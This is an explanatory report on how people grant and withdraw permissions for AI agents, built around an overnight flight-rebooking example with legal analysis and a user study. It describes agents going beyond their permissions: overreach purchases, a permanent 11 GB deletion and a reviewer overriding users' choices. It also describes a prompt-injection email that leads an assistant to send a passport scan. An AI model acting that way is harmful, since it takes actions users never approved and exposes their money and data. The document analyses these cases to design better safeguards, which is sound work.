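A useful log records what the agent did, which grant it used, and whether a person, a rule or a model approved the action. Anthropic's developer platform records most of this. Each tool call includes the result of its permission check ("allow", "ask" or "deny"), usually with the policy that produced it. An ordinary Claude user who could see this kind of record would have known that nobody had approved the email draft.

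Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* quotes earlier advice from Anthropic not to use Cowork for regulated work that needs an audit trail. Anthropic now lets organisations export Cowork activity to their monitoring systems, and individual users can review past runs of scheduled tasks.

Logs also have drawbacks. Jenkins and colleagues point out that another company may control the relevant records, and that detailed logs can amount to surveillance. A log of the traveller's night could contain their emails, location and passport number. The researchers suggest keeping routine records separate from evidence about incidents, with different rules on who can see each and for how long.

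Few people will read a full log, so a summary matters more in practice. The software should build the summary from the log, because the agent's context may have lost details during compaction. For the traveller, it should begin with money spent, messages sent, personal data disclosed, and any request whose outcome is unknown.

Delayed execution works well when waiting does little harm. Gmail can hold a sent message for up to 30 seconds so that the user can cancel it, but this doesn't help a user who is asleep. The assistant could instead hold its email to the meeting's host until 7 a.m.

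Whether an action can be undone depends on the service. DZone's *Working with Cowork Don't Be Confused* describes a user who asked Cowork to "clean up" a folder on the day Cowork launched in January 2026 and permanently lost 11 GB of files because Cowork didn't move them to the trash. Anthropic later added a prompt before permanent deletion, but it doesn't cover deletions that Claude makes by controlling the screen. Anthropic also recommends backups, which protect the user whether or not the prompt works.

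Airline tickets are harder to undo. A US Department of Transportation rule requires airlines to hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours, but only for bookings made at least a week before departure. The traveller's flight leaves the next morning, so the rule doesn't apply.

Renewal is the most useful of these safeguards for forgotten grants, because doing nothing ends the permission. UK rules require apps that read bank accounts to confirm at least every 90 days that the customer still consents. If users stop needing a grant at a random point in the cycle, it stays active for another 45 days on average under a 90-day rule and 15 days under a 30-day rule. But someone with ten grants would get about 40 renewal requests a year under the 90-day rule and about 120 under the 30-day rule, and might start approving them out of habit.

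Removing permissions from unused apps, as Android does, avoids most of those requests, but agents would need a different test. The traveller's assistant may search the travel site every week without ever booking, so the software would have to track each kind of action separately to detect that the permission to book is unused.

Some temporary permissions can end early without any action by the user. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes a coding agent that gets access to a second file for one part of its task. When that part is done, the system withdraws the access and refuses later attempts to use it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly calls for continuous checks on permissions and automated revocation.

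### Who has to honour the purchase

If the assistant stays within its grant, the traveller almost certainly has to pay for the ticket. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every US state except New York, covers "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step. Under Section 14, these programs can form a contract even if no individual knew about it, so having been asleep doesn't release the traveller from the purchase.

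It is less clear what happens if the assistant pays $900 despite the $600 limit. For a human assistant, the answer would depend on actual and apparent authority. An assistant has actual authority to do what they reasonably believe the traveller wants, based on what the traveller has said and done. An assistant has apparent authority if the traveller's conduct leads the airline to reasonably believe the assistant is authorised. An assistant who knowingly overspends has no actual authority, but the traveller may still owe the airline if the assistant had apparent authority.

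Software doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* says that a computer program can't legally be an agent and treats it as its user's instrument. The official comments on the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also call such a program a tool, whose user is generally responsible for the results. On this view the traveller would have to pay the $900. But the comments say that programs might one day act autonomously, and that courts could then adapt the Act's definition of such programs.

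No US appellate court appears to have decided whether a user must honour a deal that a language model made in breach of a recorded limit. The Ninth Circuit called Perplexity's assistant a tool, but it was interpreting an anti-hacking law, not deciding who owes money. The closest foreign precedent may be *Quoine v B2C2*. Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled in that case in 2020 that a trading platform had no right to cancel trades that automated programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court looked at what the programmer knew to decide whether anyone had known of the mistake, reasoning that the programs did exactly what he had set them to do. That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, because its developer and user may both be unable to predict what it will do.

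The traveller has a better case if the airline could see the limit. An AP2 mandate, for example, shows the seller what the user has allowed. An airline that ignores the mandate can hardly claim it reasonably relied on the assistant's authority.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that withdrawing an agent's authority doesn't by itself protect the user against a seller who deals with the agent in good faith and hasn't heard of the withdrawal. It proposes sending each revocation directly to the seller's systems so that they refuse the agent. Until such a system exists, the traveller would be wise to tell the travel site as well as change the assistant's settings.

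The traveller can also accept an unauthorised purchase by their conduct. If they know that the assistant overspent and take the flight anyway, they have probably ratified the purchase, which makes it as binding as if they had approved it beforehand.

A human assistant who exceeded their authority might have to compensate the traveller or the airline. Software has no money, so the loss falls on the user, the seller or a company that supplied the agent. Providers try to settle who is responsible in their terms. Anthropic tells Cowork users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including purchases and the actions of scheduled tasks. Consumer law may limit such terms. Several companies may also have built parts of the same agent, which makes it harder to show whose mistake caused the loss.

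The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets people claim for damage from defective software without proving fault. It covers destroyed personal data but not purely financial losses. A European user whose agent wiped a private mailbox might have a claim, while one whose agent bought the wrong ticket would have to rely on other law.

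### Who bears the loss from a payment

Payment rules protect people better against thieves than against helpers who overstep. In the United States, Regulation E limits what consumers can lose through unauthorised debit card payments and bank transfers. But its official commentary says that someone who gives another person a card and permission to use it is fully liable if that person exceeds the permission. The customer remains liable until they tell the bank that the person is no longer authorised. The official commentary on credit cards takes the same approach.

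Whether an AI agent counts as a "person" under these rules is unsettled, but the traveller may be liable in either case, because they either gave the card to another person or used a tool to make the payment themselves. In both cases, withdrawing permission in the agent's settings may not be enough to make the bank liable for later losses, so the traveller should also contact the bank.

Prompt injection makes it harder to decide whether a payment was authorised. Under Regulation E, a payment is unauthorised if a thief gets the card details by fraud and uses them. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker tricks the agent into paying and may never get the details. The customer can argue that the attacker initiated the payment, and the bank can argue that the customer's own tool did. No court appears to have resolved this.

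Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorised only if the customer consented to it, and banks must normally refund unauthorised payments. Customers can withdraw consent to a series of payments at any time, and any later payments in the series are then unauthorised. These rules work well when the bank holds the payment limit, as with variable recurring payments. They are less clear about whether a payment is unauthorised if it breaks a limit recorded only in the agent's software.

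### Withdrawing consent under the GDPR

The most direct rule on revocation is Article 7(3) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right to withdraw consent to the use of their personal data at any time and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines on consent, someone who consented with one click, swipe or keystroke must be able to withdraw just as easily, and shouldn't have to switch to a different interface to do so.

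Article 7(3) of the GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. If this rule applied to Cowork's folder permission, the version tested in June would probably have failed it, because the user gave access with a click but could permanently remove it only through the operating system or by uninstalling the app. But the rule applies only when a company relies on consent as its legal basis for using personal data. A provider may argue instead that it needs the data to perform its contract with the user, and a click on "Allow" doesn't by itself show which basis the company relies on. No court appears to have decided how the rule applies to permission prompts for AI agents.

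Withdrawal under the GDPR also applies only to the future, so it doesn't make earlier use of the data unlawful. The user can then ask the company to erase the data if it has no other legal basis for keeping it. The company must tell everyone it gave the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. To do this for the traveller's passport details, the company needs a record of where the assistant sent them.

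## The three models compared on the same work

Most of the studies described so far test only one way of giving permission. In August 2026, Yan had people supervise the same agent under three arrangements: confirming every action, leaving routine decisions to an automated reviewer, or setting standing rules in advance. The experiment doesn't include per-app opt-in, but it seems to come closest to a direct comparison of the three models with real users.

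### Eighteen actions in a simulated day

Yan studied 113 adults in the United States, recruited online, none of whom worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of tidying an inbox, getting to the airport and finishing the plans for a trip. The assistant proposed 18 actions. The day's stated goals required 11 of them, and the other 7 were overreach. Everyone saw the same plain description of each action, including any amount, recipient or data involved.

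| Category | Required | Overreach |
|---|---|---|
| Spend money | Book a $35 airport ride | Add $12 travel insurance; buy a $25 lounge pass |
| Send or publish | Reply to a dinner host; message a roommate; invite a colleague to a meeting | Call the airport; post publicly about the trip |
| Delete | Trash a promotional email; delete a duplicate itinerary | Permanently delete an old timesheet |
| Access private information | None | Read bank transactions; read private messages |
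| None of these | Search the inbox; add the trip to the calendar; correct a calendar entry; look up the travel time; draft an itinerary | None |

The 34 people in the first group had to allow or deny every action. For the 44 people in the second group, a language model had judged each action once before the experiment began. It allowed 8 actions and left 10 to the participant, including all 7 cases of overreach. The 35 people in the third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as a standing rule for each of the four named categories. The software prompted them only for actions under an "ask" rule. The five actions outside the categories ran automatically.

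### What participants let through

| | Per-action confirmation | Automated reviewer | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than per-action confirmation and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. Only the difference from per-action confirmation remained reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants in every group completed nearly all the required actions, so per-action confirmation and the automated reviewer didn't block more overreach just by refusing more of everything.

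Standing rules cut the number of prompts by about 40% compared with per-action confirmation, but they didn't reliably save time. Writing the rules took about 31 seconds, which used up most of the time saved by having fewer prompts. Someone who kept the same rules for a second day wouldn't spend that time again.

The rules offered little protection because most of them only required the assistant to ask. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. The assistant carried out 148 overreach actions in this group. Participants had approved 133 of them by hand, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

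People may have chosen "ask" because the categories were too broad. An "allow" rule for spending would cover the lounge pass as well as the airport ride, and "never" would block both. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the assistant didn't need private information for any required action, yet 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" for it and only 10 chose "never". They didn't know what would come up that day, so keeping the decision open may have seemed sensible. Participants in the data-sharing study by Wu and colleagues also often preferred to decide for one occasion only.

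Why people with standing rules approved more overreach when prompted is harder to explain. They approved each of the seven actions more often than either of the other groups. Part of the gap could come from selection, because someone who strongly objected to a category could choose "never" and would then see no prompts for it. But if every action under a "never" or "allow" rule counted as a refusal, this group would still have approved 54% of overreach, more than the others. Perhaps people who had just written rules felt that the system was already protecting them, but the experiment didn't test this.

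An approval was also not necessarily a mistake, because Yan defined overreach by the goals of the day, not by what each participant wanted. In the per-action group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and someone who reads an offer of $12 insurance and accepts it has consented to buy it. Approvals that contradicted participants' earlier answers are more worrying. Before the simulated day began, participants had said whether they would want an assistant to take similar actions. In 56 cases, someone with standing rules faced a prompt for an action to which they had earlier answered "never", and in 24 of those cases they approved it. They may have changed their minds after seeing the details, or they may have approved without much thought.

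Participants felt equally in control under all three consent models, so a user's sense of control is a poor guide to how many unwanted actions an agent completes.

### How far to trust the result

The procedure took about 11 minutes and put nobody's money or files at risk, so it can't show how people would behave after months with a real assistant. Four categories are also very coarse compared with the limits a proper standing grant can set. The results are evidence against rules of the kind Yan tested, but much weaker evidence about a grant with a price limit and a named merchant.

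Assignment to groups wasn't fully random either. Yan first assigned people at random, then recruited more for the standing-rules group to bring it closer in size to the others. These later recruits made up 19 of its 35 members, but they don't explain the result. Among first-round participants, standing rules did slightly worse than in the full sample, blocking 25.0 points less overreach than per-action confirmation and 19.0 points less than the automated reviewer. However, only 16 people in that round had standing rules.

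Yan also sorted the 18 actions into categories by hand, but a real system needs software to do this. Yan built a classifier based on a language model and tested it on 120 tools, many chosen because they were ambiguous or could do serious damage. Under a simulated "never" rule, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools the rule should have covered and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending its least confident answers to the user cut the misses to 11%. An absent user wouldn't answer those prompts, so those tools would stay blocked, but the 11% would still get past the rule.

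### The same day with nobody to answer

Yan's participants were present for every prompt. The figures below are calculated from the published counts to estimate what would have happened if the participants had been asleep. They are not findings of the study, and they assume that everyone wrote the same rules and that an unanswered request counted as a refusal.

| | Required actions completed | Overreach carried out |
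|---|---|---|
| Per-action confirmation | 0 of 11 | 0 of 7 |
| Automated reviewer | 8 of 11 (73%) | 0 of 7 |
| Standing rules, all 35 people together | 192 of 385 (50%) | 15 of 245 (6%) |

The standing-rules group let through 60% of overreach when people were present, but the figure falls to 6% when nobody is there to approve it, because participants approved nearly all the overreach that occurred (371 of 386 cases across the three groups). The improvement lasts only if unanswered requests expire. If requests waited until morning, a typical user with standing rules would wake up to about 11 of them and might well approve the overreach then.

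The standing rules contributed very little to the 50%. Of the 192 completed actions, 175 were actions such as searching the inbox, which fell outside the four categories and needed no permission. The rules covered 210 required actions and allowed 17 of them. If the per-action version had also let the five uncategorised actions run, it would have completed 5 of 11, or 45%, without any standing rules.

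Neither arrangement would reliably have booked the $35 ride to the airport. The automated reviewer left that decision to the participant, and judging by the published counts, only one of the 35 people with standing rules had allowed spending. An unattended assistant would still have updated the calendar and drafted an itinerary.

People who knew they would be asleep might have written different rules, but they could not have done much better with these four categories. For the assistant to complete all 11 required actions, they would have had to allow spending, sending and deleting, which would also have let through 5 of the 7 overreach actions. A price limit wouldn't have helped with the purchases, because the ride cost more than the insurance or the lounge pass. A useful rule would have had to specify what the assistant could buy as well as how much it could spend.

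The automated reviewer looks best in this calculation, but the evidence for it is thin. It judged each of seven overreach actions once and got all seven right, but a reviewer that misses up to a third of such actions could plausibly do the same. None of the actions came from an attacker trying to deceive the automated reviewer.

### What simulated users add

In *Janus*, Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of designs. They built six permission assistants that involve the user in different ways and ran them in three scenarios, with three synthetic responders in place of real users. They report that user input can significantly strengthen privacy and security, and that AI help with decisions can reduce the user's mental effort. No design worked best in every context.

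One of the six turns a single decision into a broader rule. Yan reports that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. The traveller would have a similar problem if approval for one flight were treated as approval for flights in general.

*Janus* seems more optimistic about user input than Yan's experiment, in which people approved a large share of the overreach they saw. The difference may arise because *Janus* used a simulated user. Zhang and colleagues, who did the same, caution that real people may give inconsistent instructions, be unavailable, or be influenced by how an agent words a request. Brigham and colleagues themselves say that designers must account for fatigue. Their assistants also represent types of design rather than commercial products, as Michael and Roesner point out, so the results don't rank the agents people can buy.

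### The overnight flight: a suitable seat for $340

No study has tested per-app opt-in and a limited standing grant on the same unattended task, so this section uses the traveller's flight as a thought experiment. Suppose that under per-action confirmation, the assistant can read and search freely but must ask before it buys or sends anything, and unanswered requests expire. Under per-app opt-in, it has ongoing access to the mailbox, the calendar, a folder of documents and the travel site, which has a card on file. Under the standing grant, it may make up to two bookings on that site, costing no more than $400 each and $600 in total, for travel arriving by 12:30 p.m., and it may not email identity documents.

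At 10:45 p.m. the assistant finds a $340 seat that arrives at 11 a.m. With per-action confirmation, it sends a request to the traveller's phone, and the request expires unseen. The traveller wakes at 6 a.m. and finds a shortlist. If the seat had a 10% chance of selling each hour, it would have a 47% chance of still being available.

With per-app opt-in, the assistant buys the seat while the traveller is asleep. This is a good result, but it depends on the model's judgement, because the same permission would have let the assistant buy a worse seat. *PAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues) describes this as a general weakness of OAuth, which permits a type of operation, such as making transfers, rather than the particular transfer the task requires.

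The standing grant also produces a ticket, after software has checked the price and arrival time. The software has to check the fare that the site is about to charge. If the fare rises to $420 between the search and the payment, a check on the search result would pass and the traveller would pay too much. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines agents that make lasting changes based on evidence that was valid earlier, such as a saved copy of a web page or an old approval.

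### The last suitable seat costs $410

Suppose the only seat on a flight that arrives in time costs $410. Per-action confirmation works well if the traveller is awake, since they can see that $410 is reasonable and approve it in seconds. If they are asleep, they get the same shortlist as before.

The assistant with per-app access buys the seat, as the traveller would have wanted. But the same permission would also let it buy a $4,000 seat, so the traveller again depends on the assistant's judgment about how much to spend.

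The standing grant blocks the purchase, but it can let the assistant place a hold if the airline offers one. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) explains that the booking record carries a ticketing time limit, after which the system releases the seat. If the limit runs past six in the morning, the assistant can hold the $410 seat and the traveller can confirm it after waking up. For a flight that leaves a few hours later, the limit may be too short to last until then.

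Waiting for confirmation is sometimes the better choice. If the host emails at midnight to postpone the meeting by a week, the assistant that needs per-action confirmation hasn't yet bought the $340 seat. The assistants with per-app opt-in and a standing grant bought it at 10:45 p.m., before the email arrived, and the user may lose the money.

A second cancellation would cause a different problem for the grant. *ActWithin* (2026), a paper on delegated payments, notes that the rule for specifying items in AP2's checkout mandates doesn't by itself let one open mandate cover several checkouts. The traveller might therefore need to sign two mandates before bed, one for each booking, even though a single budget can cover both payments.

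Or the travel site might fail to confirm the first booking. The $340 would then have to stay reserved, leaving $260 for a second attempt. If the $340 were released too early, it could be spent on another booking while the first was still binding. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) works through a similar case, in which an airline is trying to reserve 300 hotel rooms after a disruption and a confirmation goes missing.

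### An email from "airline support"

In the third version, the traveller receives the fake airline email asking for a passport scan, and the assistant mistakes it for an instruction.

With per-action confirmation, the assistant prepares a reply and asks permission to send it. Nobody answers, so the scan isn't sent. But if the software keeps the request in a queue, the traveller may approve it in the morning along with the ticket, because they are in a hurry and the message looks like part of the rebooking they asked for.

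Per-app opt-in fails badly here because the assistant is allowed to both open the documents folder and send email. The traveller could have prevented this by not opting in the documents folder, or by using a read-only mail connector.

The standing grant blocks the email because it explicitly bans sending identity documents. It wouldn't stop an attack that stayed within its limits, such as one that steered the assistant to a bad seat.

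| | Per-action confirmation | Per-app opt-in | Limited standing grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| $340 seat | Not bought, and may be gone by morning | Bought | Bought |
| $410 seat | Not bought | Bought, with no upper limit on the fare | Blocked, but held if possible |
| Meeting postponed at midnight | Nothing spent | Ticket already bought | Ticket already bought |
| Request for a passport scan | Not sent overnight | Sent | Blocked |

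The traveller gets the most from the standing grant, but only because someone thought to set the right limits at ten in the evening. If they had forgotten to ban emailing documents and had allowed the assistant to send messages, the grant might have protected against the fake email no better than per-app opt-in.

### The models side by side

| | Per-action confirmation | Per-app opt-in | Limited standing grant |
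|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions required | One for every protected action | One for every app | One for each kind of task, with several limits to set |
| When nobody answers | Protected actions don't happen | Actions in approved apps go ahead | Actions within the limits go ahead and others don't |
| Worst-case harm | Little overnight, but later a careless approval can allow almost anything | Anything the agent can do with the approved apps, including moving data between them | The spending limit, plus any leak or deletion the grant fails to rule out |
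| Fit to context | Very good if the user is available and reads the prompt | Poor, because one answer covers every use of the app | Good for events the user foresaw and poor for others |
| Ease of withdrawal | Nothing to withdraw, unless the user chose "Always allow" | Usually simple, if the user remembers the app | Simple if one record holds the whole grant |

The number of decisions matters more for regular use than for a single flight. If the traveller flew 20 times a year and confirmed three actions per trip, per-action confirmation would require 60 decisions. The four app approvals would cover all 20 trips, and so would a renewable grant, although its dates and price limits would need changing. The approach that requires decisions least often also gives forgotten permissions the most time to cause trouble.

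Withdrawal can be harder than the table suggests. The Model Context Protocol has no way to revoke a permission, according to *Options, Not Clicks*, so each host application has to provide its own. *AC4A* (2026), which describes a permission system for agents, also points out that removing one of two overlapping permissions may not end the access if the other still covers it. The traveller could cancel the flight grant, and the assistant could still book because of an "Always allow" given to the travel site months before.

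### Combining the models

The three models can work together, because they control different things. For the flight, a layered arrangement might look like this:

1. **App access sets the outer boundary.** The assistant can use the mailbox, calendar and travel site. It has no access to the documents folder, so it can't send the passport scan even if every later check fails.
2. **Fixed prohibitions come next.** No agent may email identity documents or cancel an existing booking, whatever else the traveller has allowed.
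3. **The standing grant covers expected actions.** The assistant can buy a suitable seat within the limits on price and arrival time.
4. **An automated reviewer can refuse an action that the grant allows.** It might stop a purchase if the seller's page looks fraudulent. It can't approve anything outside the grant.
5. **Per-action confirmation handles the rest.** If the assistant wants a $410 seat, it places a hold and leaves a request for the morning.

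Conleash follows a shorter version of this order. It checks prohibitions first, then earlier approvals, and then prompts the user. All 16 participants in its user study said they trusted this approach more than leaving consent to a language model.

Layers add protection only if each of them can refuse. Let A be the set of calls that the approved apps permit, G the calls within the grant, R the calls the reviewer accepts, and D the prohibited calls. A call should run unattended only if it belongs to

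(A ∩ G ∩ R) \ D

If every layer must approve a call, adding another check can only shrink the set of allowed calls. If any one layer could approve a call by itself, the set would be A ∪ G ∪ R, and adding layers would make the agent less restricted.

Each check in a stack may also block something useful. Yan's published counts allow a rough estimate of this effect, again by arithmetic rather than experiment. The estimate assumes that the users are asleep and that the automated reviewer makes the same decisions as it did in the study.

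| Arrangement overnight | Required actions completed | Overreach carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Standing rules alone | 192 of 385 (50%) | 15 of 245 (6%) |
| Reviewer must also agree | 181 of 385 (47%) | 0 |
| Reviewer also answers for "ask" rules | 274 of 385 (71%) | 0 |

Requiring the reviewer's agreement would have prevented all 15 cases of overreach but lost 11 required actions, which is a good exchange. Letting the reviewer answer for the user whenever a rule required asking would have gained 93 more required actions, all of them messages such as the reply to the dinner host. But these users had specifically said they wanted to be asked, so a reviewer that answers for them gets more done by ignoring their choice, unless they have agreed to let it decide while they're away. An interface could offer this as a separate option, such as "ask me, but let the reviewer decide routine messages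 overnight".

Users may find such an arrangement hard to set up in current products. When Michael and Roesner tested Codex in mid-2026, its automated reviewer applied to every tool in a session, so a user couldn't have it review messages but leave purchases to a person. They also found no way to set permissions for the remote browser in ChatGPT's agent mode. The agent could use Gmail freely through that browser, even though Gmail needed approval in the ordinary chat.

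The layers also have to stay in place when the agent changes its plan, as Salerno and colleagues recommend. If the travel site goes down at midnight, for instance, the assistant may look for the same seat on another site. That might still serve the traveller's goal, but the grant covers only the original site, so the new plan needs new permission.

Yan suggests that interfaces preview which actions a set of rules would send back to the user. This would be especially useful before the user goes away. At ten in the evening, the software could list a few actions the assistant might take overnight and show what would happen to each if nobody answered. The traveller would see that a $410 seat would be blocked, and could raise the limit or allow a hold before going to sleep.
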